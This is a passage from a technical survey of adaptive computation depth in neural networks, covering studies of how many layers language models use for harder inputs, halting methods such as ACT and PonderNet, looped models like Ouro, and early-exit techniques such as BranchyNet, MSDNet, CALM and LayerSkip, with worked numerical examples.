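The clearest evidence that depth varies in language models comes from single tokens in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues ran several models on Wikipedia passages and recorded the first layer at which each model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

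Part of this difference comes from early layers predicting common tokens by default. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. If early layers favour "the" almost regardless of the text, then "the" will be the top prediction early whenever it happens to be the final answer, even if those layers have done nothing to establish that it is right. About 80% of these first-layer guesses change before the end, so a rule that stopped at layer 1 because the prediction was "the" would usually be wrong. Gupta and colleagues also measured the last time a token became the top prediction, which is closer to prediction depth, and found a similar order among the word types. But this measure also counts a default prediction as settled early if no later layer changes it.

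Word frequency alone makes it harder to explain when a model settles on its answer to a factual question. When a correct answer was three tokens long, like "New York City", the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. Tokens within a single answer can differ by about 15 layers, and a study that averages over whole answers would hide this difference.

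### Evidence that harder problems don't use more depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied whole problems, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream relative to what the stream already contains. This relative contribution drops sharply around the middle of the network, and at about the same point the layers switch from mostly cancelling parts of the stream to mostly strengthening what it contains.

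They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the later layers' outputs changed. When they skipped a layer in the second half and looked only at the tokens that came afterwards, almost nothing changed, apart from a few special layers at the very top. From such measurements they computed a depth score,

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L),

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. If the effects in a four-layer model are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10 = 3. A model that relies on later layers for harder problems should have a higher score on them.

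The score didn't rise with the difficulty level of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. Csordás and colleagues used 20 examples for each level, so they might have missed a shift of a layer or two. They also checked whether the model handled later steps of individual arithmetic problems in later layers, but found that every part of the expression mattered until about the middle of the network. This is evidence against the model working through a sum from left to right, but a model that combined neighbouring steps in pairs wouldn't leave later steps to later layers either.

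Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to 12 models based on Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model moves from building its answer to refining it, which they call the effective depth, and measured it in three ways. The cosine measure takes the layer at which contributions switch from cancelling to strengthening. The other two use the logit lens: one takes the layer at which the distance from the final probabilities falls below half its maximum, and the other the layer at which the top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The tests were HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME24 (competition mathematics). Three of the 12 models show the range of results:

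| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (64 layers) | Cosine | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| | Distance | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (48 layers) | Cosine | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| | Distance | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Cosine | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| | Distance | 20 | 1 | 24 |
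| | Top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that effective depth stays about the same however difficult the input is. They also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, and found no increase in effective depth. The reasoning versions seem to do better by writing more tokens rather than by doing more computation per token.

The differences between tests are small but not entirely random. On the cosine measure, effective depth was one to four layers greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag for seven of the 12 models, and the same for the other five. The two logit-lens measures show no consistent direction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are also unstable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's measured effective depth is 20 on one test, 1 on the next and 24 on the third, which is hardly plausible.

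### Evidence from family stories

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* Their prompts were short family stories that end just before the answer, such as "Omar has a son called Ravi. Ravi has a sister called Lena. Therefore, Lena is Omar's". The model has to produce "daughter" as its next token, without writing out any reasoning. This story has two links, or hops. The test used 100 stories for each number of hops from 2 to 10. The models ranged from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

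With the logit lens, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains, as one would expect if longer chains take more layers. But the pretrained models got many of the long stories wrong, and the lens can't show how many layers a right answer would take if the model never reaches it.

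For the patching experiments, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, for instance from "brother" to "uncle". They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the original answer recovered. Suppose "brother" scores 4 points more than "uncle" in the original run and 2 points less in the altered run. If copying one vector puts "brother" 2.5 points ahead, the recovery is

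(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75.

If patching the altered word at some layer gives high recovery, its information hasn't yet moved to later tokens, or the last token will still read it directly from that position. If patching the last token gives high recovery, the information has already arrived there. If neither patch works, the information is passing through other tokens.

In longer stories, information generally left the altered word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier in stories made up only of brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relations. The pretrained models therefore seem to use more layers for longer chains, partly by starting at an earlier layer. Prediction depth would miss this earlier start because it measures only when an answer settles.

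Curth and colleagues then finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, they changed only the attention parts. These models began combining relations earlier and finished later when chains were longer, but their correct answers became readable at about the same layer for every chain length. Full finetuning, which changes all the parameters, gave the study's clearest evidence that harder inputs use more layers. After it, the answers to harder stories also became readable later, especially in the larger models.

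The fully finetuned models lost their general language ability, and their accuracy dropped on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models kept both their language ability and their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses its full depth on stories as long as those in its training data has no layers left for longer ones. They also suspect that a general model can't use more layers for family relations because its early layers have to assemble words from tokens.

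### Why the studies disagree

Averaging probably explains much of the difference between these results. Curth and colleagues measured one token, which had to contain the whole answer. The other two studies averaged over the tokens of longer answers, most of which may be easy even when the problem is hard. If five tokens in a 200-token solution settle ten layers later than usual, the average rises by a quarter of a layer. A harder problem may also need more written steps without any single step needing more layers.

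Difficulty also means different things in these studies. Competition mathematics is harder than everyday reasoning for many reasons, including the knowledge it requires, which extra layers can't supply. The family stories differ mainly in the number of hops. Even there, the expected difference is roughly a few layers, because combining relations in pairs takes one round for two hops and four rounds for ten. A coarse measure could easily miss a difference that small.

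The measures record different events. A layer's contribution can be small and still change the answer, or large and leave it unchanged. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses late layers that finish the answer at the current token. Decoding the answer from that token does detect them. Curth and colleagues' experiments avoid more of these problems than the earlier experiments, but they cover one narrow task, with about 30 stories per setting in the patching runs.

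Training also seems to matter, and the two sides partly agree on this. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems and found that later steps did use more layers, especially in MoEUT, a looped design. Finetuning a Llama model mostly didn't produce this effect. They inspected only a few examples, but their findings and the results of full finetuning together suggest that ordinary transformers can learn to match depth to difficulty, and that general pretraining does little to encourage this.

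### A readable answer doesn't mean that later layers are idle

When a lens shows the right answer at layer 20 of 32, the last 12 layers may still be needed, because the lens may be doing some of their computation. The tuned lens applies a correction learned from the model's final output, so it can make up for steps the model has not yet taken. Curth and colleagues chose the plain logit lens for this reason.

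Later layers also change the probabilities even when the top token stays the same, which affects text sampled from the model. Curth and colleagues found that the models' predictions first became more concentrated on a few words and then spread out again in the final layers, which may correct overconfidence. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer disturbed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one, but hardly affected later tokens.

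Sometimes the last layers replace the answer. On ten-hop stories, the logit lens decoded the correct relation from Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers up to 50% of the time, but the model's final accuracy was only 10%. It often ended by predicting a row of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues partly attribute this to the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in the model's training. An early exit would have scored better here, but only because the later layers were still changing the answer.

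## How can a network learn when to stop?

Ordinary training doesn't reward early answers, so designers who want variable depth usually add a halting gate and a training incentive to use it. Training makes small changes to each parameter to lower the loss, but the number of steps can only change by a whole number. Halting methods therefore give each possible stopping point a weight or a probability, which can change gradually.

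### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks. An ordinary recurrent network updates the memory it carries forward, called its state, once for each item in a sequence. With ACT it can make several updates, using the same parameters each time. After update n, a halting unit reads the state sₙ and outputs a value between 0 and 1,

hₙ = σ(W · sₙ + b),

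where training sets W and b, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step N for which

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε.

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it, the network could never stop after a single step, because σ never quite reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights. Each step before the last gets its own halting value as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier values. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs at all the steps, and the state it carries forward is the same average of the states. Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8:

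| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so N = 3 and R = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the network is answering a yes-or-no question and its probability of "yes" is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three steps, its final answer is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.77.

With no limit on computation, a network tends to keep computing for as long as it can. Graves therefore added a *ponder cost* of N + R for each item, which is 3.6 here. Training minimises the prediction loss plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ is a time penalty chosen by the designer.

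N alone would give training no direction, since a slight change in the halting values usually leaves it at 3. The remainder provides a direction, because raising h₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers R to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. If training keeps raising the early values, their total eventually reaches 0.99 at step 2, so the network stops there without a third step and the cost drops suddenly. With h₁ at 0.1, the cost is about 3.01 when h₂ is just below 0.89 and 2.9 when h₂ is 0.89. Graves's training procedure ignores these jumps.

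Graves tried treating each halting value as a probability of stopping and penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep the expected number low while running more steps. For example, with halting values of 0.98, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, a network runs five steps, but the expected number is about 1.07. The fifth output has a weight of only about 0.02, but the network can make it dominate the average by making the numbers in that output very large. ACT's own penalty for the same five values is 5.02.

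### What the networks learned

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks. In the parity task, a network with a single hidden layer had to decide whether a list of 64 entries contained an odd number of ones. With one update per list, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. On chains of up to ten logical operations, the error fell from about 20% to almost zero. Networks with ACT solved addition perfectly at every time penalty tested, and the most efficient ones used about one step per digit. On sorting up to 15 numbers, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

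The networks often took more steps on harder inputs. In the more successful parity networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits. But some logic networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation.

These results are stronger evidence that extra steps help than that varying the number of steps helps. The networks without ACT made one update per item, and Graves didn't compare ACT with networks that always made, say, five. He also designed the parity, logic and addition tasks to favour ACT, by putting a problem that takes many steps into a single input.

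On Wikipedia text, ACT barely improved the predictions. The network used more computation steps at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops. A space nearly always follows a full stop, so the difficulty of predicting the next character can't explain the extra steps there. Graves suggests that the network was preparing to predict the next word or clause.

One passage contained two random ID numbers. The prediction error was high throughout the digits, yet the network took no extra steps on them. This is the right behaviour, because more computation doesn't make random digits easier to predict. The ponder cost can explain it, since extra steps raise that cost even when they don't lower the prediction error. However, the evidence is weak, because it comes from one network's behaviour on two numbers, and the networks used few extra steps anywhere in this text.

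ACT is also hard to tune. If the time penalty is too high, the network takes one step on every input, as it would without ACT. If it is too low, the network wastes computation. Graves trained 20 networks for each of many penalties and found their behaviour quite sensitive to the choice. No value is obviously right, because the penalty sets a trade-off between prediction error and time, which have no common unit.

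### Stopping as a probability

In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer that uses ACT to set the number of loops for each token.

By then, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, had shown that ACT can be seen as roughly approximating a model in which stopping is random. In image classifiers, their version matched ACT's trade-off between accuracy and computation. It also worked when the trained network used a much simpler rule and stopped as soon as a halting value exceeded 0.5. Classifiers trained with ACT lost at least 5% of their accuracy under this rule, because their halting weights were still spread over several steps and no single step's output was as good as the average.

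Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, built the probabilities into the training of the network. In PonderNet, the halting value λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

The halting values from the earlier example now give:

- p₁ = 0.1
- p₂ = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
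- p₃ = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

The remaining 0.126 is the probability of going beyond step 3. If the maximum is three steps, this remainder can be added to p₃, raising it to 0.63. When PonderNet is used, a random draw at each step determines whether it stops, and it outputs the prediction from the step where it stops. The same input can therefore take a different number of steps on different runs.

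The training loss is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N + β · KL(p ‖ prior),

where Lₙ is the prediction loss at step n. If the losses at three steps are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.27 and 0.63, the first part comes to 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.126 = 0.596. The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, a reference distribution that the designer picks in advance, and β sets how much this matters. PonderNet uses a geometric prior, which has the same chance λₚ of stopping at every step and so an average of 1/λₚ steps. With λₚ = 0.2, the prior probabilities start at 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the average is five steps.

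PonderNet avoids several of ACT's faults. It averages the losses instead of the outputs, so each step has to produce a good prediction on its own, and inflating the last output doesn't help. Over a fixed number of steps, the loss changes smoothly with the halting values, without the jumps in ACT's cost. Its prior is also easier to choose than ACT's time penalty because it corresponds to a number of steps.

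On parity, Banino and colleagues found that ACT succeeded for only a few settings of its time penalty, and even then its results varied widely between runs. PonderNet failed with only one of the priors they tested, which averaged about one step (λₚ = 0.9). When the prior averaged ten steps, PonderNet learned to use about three. After training on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries, PonderNet was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96 and increased its steps to about five, while ACT did no better than chance.

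Banino and colleagues then compared PonderNet with the Universal Transformer on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories. Both used the same transformer design and solved all 20 tasks. By their count, PonderNet took 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer.

Training PonderNet takes more computation because the network has to run and score every step until the stopping probabilities add up to at least 95%. Training several PonderNet modules in a row is even harder, because it would have to consider every combination of their stopping points.

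### Why gates collapse

A gate collapses when it gives nearly every input the same depth, usually the minimum or the maximum. This happens because the gate and the predictions affect each other's training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe how this can make a gate run every loop. Later loops usually have a slightly lower loss, so training makes the gate more likely to stop at them. The stopping probabilities also determine how much each loop's prediction counts in the loss, so the later loops get more of the training. As they improve, their probabilities rise further, until the gate always runs every loop.

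The same process can work in the other direction. If a heavy time penalty or a strong prior favours the first step early in training, the later steps receive little training and never become good enough to be worth running. Designers have guarded against both outcomes by choosing the gate's starting values. Graves started the halting unit's bias b at 1, which makes stopping likely at first and prevents very long runs. Figurnov and colleagues started it at −3, which gives a halting value of about 5%, so that their classifiers' later layers wouldn't go unused.

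A prior counters collapse by keeping some probability on every step, so that all of them continue to receive training. Its effect can be calculated. If the losses are held fixed, the probabilities that minimise PonderNet's loss are proportional to

πₜ × exp(−Lₜ / β),

where πₜ is the prior probability of step t. Suppose a model with four loops has the losses in the first row of this table, and β is 0.05:

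| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Best probabilities, no prior | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform prior | 4% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Geometric prior, λₚ = 0.5 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

Without a prior, the last loop gets all the probability even if its loss is only 0.01 lower. A uniform prior, which treats every loop alike, keeps the other loops in use. A geometric prior makes loop 2 the most likely exit. A larger β pulls the probabilities closer to the prior. If β is too large, the gate gives every input nearly the same distribution, regardless of its losses.

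### Ouro

Zhu and colleagues used a gate of this kind in Ouro, a pair of language models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. They began with eight loops, but training became unstable and the loss spiked, so they reduced the maximum to four. The smaller model can therefore exit after 24, 48, 72 or 96 layer applications.

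Ouro's gate produces stopping probabilities in the same way as PonderNet's, and the fourth loop is assigned the remaining probability. At inference, the model exits at the first loop where the cumulative probability reaches a threshold, instead of sampling the exit at random. For the halting values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.37, 0.874 and 1, so the model exits at loop 3 with a threshold of 0.8 and at loop 4 with a threshold of 0.9.

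During the main training, the loss for each token is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄ − β · H(p).

H is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to using a uniform prior, since the two losses differ only by a constant. Zhu and colleagues first set β to 0.1 and later halved it, partly so that the gate's probabilities could depart further from an even spread.

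Zhu and colleagues also tested different priors on a smaller model with 776 million parameters and four loops. The uniform prior gave a lower training loss than any of the geometric priors, and the gap was wider for geometric priors that favoured earlier exits. Some of this gap may arise simply because a prior that favours early exits gives more weight to the loops with the highest losses. But they also report that the uniform prior led to better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

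A uniform prior prevents collapse without putting any price on computation. If loops 3 and 4 are equally good, it favours them equally. Zhu and colleagues added the price in a second stage, in which they froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured the improvement I from one more loop, meaning the fall in loss from loop t − 1 to loop t, or zero if the loss didn't fall. The gate's target probability of continuing after loop t is

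w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)).

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, so the gate should nearly always continue. With no improvement, the target is still 0.44, and it can't go lower because I is never negative. If the gate gave the matching 56% chance of stopping after every loop, the cumulative probability of stopping would be 56% after one loop, 81% after two and 92% after three. With a threshold of 90%, the model would run three of its four loops even on a token that had stopped improving after the first. To save more computation, a user has to lower the threshold.

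The target also accounts for only one loop at a time. If a token's loss is 3.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.5 over the four loops, the target after loop 3 favours stopping, even though loop 4 would greatly reduce the loss. The gate that Wang and colleagues trained for their looped model avoids this by comparing the current loss with the losses at all deeper loops.

### Exit results on MMLU

Zhu and colleagues tested the exits on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With a fixed number of loops, the smaller Ouro model scored 41.2%, 60.4%, 66.7% and 67.5% after one, two, three and four loops. With the gate from the second training stage, it used an average of 2.5 loops, nearly 40% fewer than four, and scored 66%, about 1.5 points below its four-loop score.

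The gate from the main training alone reached about 64% at the same average of 2.5 loops. Sending a random half of the questions through two loops and the other half through three would give the same average and score about 63.6%, less than half a point lower. Zhu and colleagues describe the gate's result as substantially better than a fixed number of loops, but the random split is a fairer comparison. The gate trained directly on the improvement in loss scored about 2.4 points above the random split, so most of the benefit came from that training. A simple untrained rule, which stopped when the model's state changed little between loops, came within one or two points of this better gate.

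These figures count the loops up to the chosen exit. Le and colleagues, citing Vendrell and colleagues, report that in the released Ouro code the threshold determines which loop's prediction the model returns, but the model still runs the remaining loops. Variable exits also complicated Zhu and colleagues' attempts at reinforcement learning, because fast text-generation software is built for a fixed path through the network. They tried generating text with all four loops and simulating the early exits afterwards, but this didn't improve the model.

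### Separate gates for each loop

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of collapse in *AdaPonderLM*. When a 70-million-parameter looped model used the same gate after every loop, training often ended with almost no tokens stopping or with all of them stopping at the first loop. The researchers gave each loop its own gate and changed the penalty. Gate values in AdaPonderLM work the opposite way from ACT's, so a token stops when its value falls close to zero. The penalty is the average of the lowest 10% of gate values, so it pushes only the tokens closest to stopping. Once a token stops, it stays stopped, and later loops reuse its stored attention data.

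In models of four sizes, the arithmetic fell from 4 times that of a single pass to 3.7 or 3.8 times. This is a modest saving of 5 to 8%, although the paper's summary gives about 10%. Prediction quality stayed about the same. In the largest model, average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 60.4% to 59.6%. The gates determine where the model saves computation, but the designer largely determines how much it saves by choosing the share of gate values to penalise.

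It isn't clear that the gates choose well enough to be worth using. In one experiment, a gated model with up to five loops had a loss of 2.729 after about 10% of its computation was removed, leaving the equivalent of about four and a half loops. A model that always ran four loops used less computation and had a loss of 2.728.

Song and colleagues also found that the tokens that ran longest had the highest loss, which they take as a sign that computation goes to hard tokens. But many of those tokens may just be unpredictable, like the name after "My name is". In another test, the learned gates beat two fixed schedules that used the same amount of computation. The fixed schedules also used the gate values to select tokens, so the test only compared ways of deciding how many tokens to stop at each loop, not which tokens to stop.

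### Loops that stop changing anything

A model can also waste loops without its gate collapsing. If it is trained to predict well after every loop, the early loops may do nearly all the useful computation, so the later ones barely improve the prediction. Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Bae and colleagues on a two-loop version of the language model Gemma. Raising the weight on the first exit's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 improved accuracy at both exits, from 42.1% to 46.0% at the first and from 52.4% to 52.6% at the last. A weight of 0.30 raised accuracy at the first exit to 48.5% but lowered it at the last to 52.2%.

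Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) found that simple early-exit training left a looped model's internal state almost unchanged in its later loops. In their model, LoopFormer, each loop also receives as input the fraction of the computation already completed and the fraction that this loop should cover. Each loop covers a quarter of the computation in a run of four equal loops and an eighth in a run of eight, so the same layers can take larger or smaller steps.

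For each batch of training text, they ran the model once with the maximum number of loops and once with a randomly chosen smaller number. The loss includes the prediction errors of both runs and the difference between their final states, and training adjusts the shorter run to match the longer one. This table compares LoopFormer with the simple early-exit model on perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Both models have three layers and up to eight loops:

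| Loops | Simple early exit | LoopFormer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.61 | 14.30 |
| 4 | 11.66 | 11.12 |
| 8 | 11.60 | 10.28 |

The simple model gained almost nothing from its last four loops, while LoopFormer continued to improve. But the simple model was clearly better with only two loops. LoopFormer therefore gives up some performance at the earliest exits to make the later loops useful.

In LoopFormer, the user rather than a gate sets the number of loops for a whole text. The model therefore doesn't use more computation on harder inputs, which Ciccone and colleagues list as a limitation. The user can also choose how to divide the computation between the loops. With four loops, the best and worst divisions differed in perplexity by about 1.4, and the best ones took large steps first and smaller steps later.

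## How do early exits and token routing work?

A looped network can stop after any loop because the next loop would only apply the same layers again. In a network with distinct layers, the designer chooses the possible exits in advance and trains the network to give usable answers there. Token routing instead varies depth by having each layer or loop process only some of the tokens, while the others skip it unchanged.

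### Exits in image classifiers

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, attached small extra classifiers to the early layers of three image networks. They trained all the exits together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses,

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N.

When the trained network classifies an image, each exit computes the entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability. The image leaves at the first exit where the entropy is below a threshold, and the remaining layers don't run.

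| Network and dataset | Left at first exit | Left at second exit | Reached the end | Accuracy without and with exits | GPU time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 94.3% | (none) | 5.6% | 99.20%, 99.25% | 1.58 ms, 0.34 ms |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 78.38%, 79.19% | 3.15 ms, 1.30 ms |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR10 | 41.5% | 13.8% | 44.7% | 80.70%, 79.17% | 70.9 ms, 37.2 ms |

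In AlexNet, an image could leave at the first exit only if one class had a probability above 99.999% (a threshold of 0.0001), and at the second only if one class had a probability of about 99% or more (a threshold of 0.05). The network still got 20.8% of images wrong, and only 9.2% reached the last exit, so at least 11.6% of all images left early with a wrong answer that had a probability of about 99% or more.

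The timings are for one image at a time. In a larger batch, every image has to exit the network before the next batch can start, so one hard image can hold up all the others.

### How early exits can damage later layers

Teerapittayanon and colleagues found that giving more weight to early exits made the later ones more accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. When they added a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's, the final classifier's accuracy on CIFAR100 fell by up to 7%. The drop was larger when the intermediate classifier was earlier in the network.

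They attribute the damage to the early exit changing what the layers before it learn. A layer that must support an immediate answer may discard detail that doesn't help at that point, such as the texture of an animal's fur, although later layers could have used it to tell similar species apart. ResNets suffer this damage even though they add each layer's output to a running total, as transformers do, so that design doesn't prevent it by itself.

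The disagreement may come from the baselines. An extra loss can help a network that has overfitted its training data, and the CIFAR10 networks in BranchyNet were weak, with about 80% accuracy. Huang and colleagues exceeded 93% with fewer than a million parameters.

Huang and colleagues' network, MSDNet, has two features that make early exits work better. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so later layers can recover detail that an intermediate layer discarded. MSDNet also represents the image at several resolutions throughout. Ordinary convolutional networks start with fine detail and form a coarse view of the whole image only near the end, so their early classifiers lack the information that best identifies an object. MSDNet has a coarse view from the first layer, and all its classifiers use it.

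An image leaves MSDNet when its highest class probability passes a threshold, and Huang and colleagues set the thresholds to fit a computing budget. They assume that an image has the same chance q of leaving at each exit it reaches. Suppose images leaving at three exits use 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, and q is 0.5. The shares leaving at each exit are in the ratio 0.5 : 0.25 : 0.125, or 57%, 29% and 14%, so an image uses 1.71 units on average. For each budget, they solve for q, then choose thresholds that produce the resulting shares on a separate set of images.

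With an average of 1.7 billion FLOPs per image, MSDNet classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about 6 points more than a ResNet using the same amount of computation. Some of this gain comes from MSDNet's design rather than its exits. When Huang and colleagues applied the same exit rule to a series of five ResNets, from small to large, the series did no better than the individual networks. Each ResNet had to start again from the pixels, whereas each MSDNet exit builds on the computation done for the previous one.

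### Exiting token by token

An image classifier can discard an image's internal vectors once the image exits, but a language model uses the vectors of earlier tokens to process later ones. At each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the current token receives. Models store keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

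Suppose token A exits after layer 2 of a four-layer model, and the next token, B, runs all four layers. At layers 3 and 4, B's attention needs A's keys and values, but the model never computed them because A had already exited. To show what the remedies do, we can treat A's vector as a single number. It is 1 at the start, 1.5 after layer 1 and 2 after layer 2, and it would have been 2.4 after layer 3. Each layer computes A's key by multiplying the number that enters it by a fixed weight. The weights for layers 1 to 4 are 1, −2, 3 and 2, in that order.

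| Remedy | A's key at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (A runs every layer) | 1 | −3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Copy A's state upward | 1 | −3 | 6 | 4 |
| Reuse A's last cached key | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Leave A out | 1 | −3 | none | none |
| Run A's missing layers later | 1 | −3 | 6 | 4.8 |

Copying the state upward treats A's vector as if layers 3 and 4 had left it unchanged. Layer 3's key is exact, because its input is the vector A had when it exited, but layer 4's key is slightly wrong, because its input is missing what layer 3 would have added. The model still has to compute a key and a value for every skipped layer, but it can compute them all at once because they use the same vector.

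In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) trained CALM, a version of the language model T5, to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on later layers. CALM exits at the first layer where a confidence score reaches a threshold. In the most effective version, the score is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. CALM can also start with a stricter threshold and relax it as the text continues, because an early mistake can affect everything written after it.

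To isolate the effect of missing attention data, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that exited at the earliest layer whose top token matched the last layer's. On news summaries, a model scored 38.32 on a measure of overlap with human summaries when it ran all eight decoder layers. With the oracle and copied states, it scored 38.24 and used only 1.53 layers per token on average. When they copied the last cached keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. The toy example suggests that the score fell because the copied keys were made with the wrong layer's weights. There, layer 3 would receive a key of −3 made with layer 2's weight, when its own weight would have produced 6.

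Copying may work better in this test than it would in many current models. T5 has a separate encoder that processes the whole article, and the decoder always has access to the encoder's complete output. Copying affects only what the decoder stores about the summary written so far.

Reusing cached entries is more reasonable in a looped network, where every loop computes keys with the same weights. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Mixture-of-Recursions* that the keys and values from different loops of such a model were closely aligned. According to Le and colleagues, when a token has no entry at the current loop, the looped network Huginn uses that token's latest entry.

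The exact remedy is to run the missing layers later. The model sets the exited tokens aside and, when a later token needs the deep layers, runs the waiting tokens through those layers as a batch. This saves time because a graphics processor handles several tokens much faster together than separately. It saves little arithmetic, since most tokens eventually go through every layer. Bae and colleagues also point out that the method requires complex engineering.

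Using fewer layers doesn't always reduce the amount of arithmetic. To get its confidence score, CALM computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary after each layer. At one setting for news summaries, CALM used an average of 2.62 of its eight decoder layers and ran an estimated 2.57 times as fast as the full model, but the decoder's FLOPs per token roughly doubled. The speedup was possible because the next layer can start while the model computes the score.

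### Drafting with early layers

If the model will run the skipped layers anyway, it can also use them to check the early answers, as *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) does. The model drafts several tokens, exiting at the same early layer each time. The remaining layers then process the whole draft in one pass and give the full model's prediction at each position. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the first mismatched token with the full model's choice, and starts a new draft.

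Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers, and the check accepts the first two and replaces the third. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer applications in sequence and the check takes another 24, for a total of 56, compared with 96 for ordinary generation of the same three tokens. But the total work is greater, because four tokens rather than three go through all 32 layers. The check reuses the keys and values that the first eight layers have already stored and fills in the missing ones.

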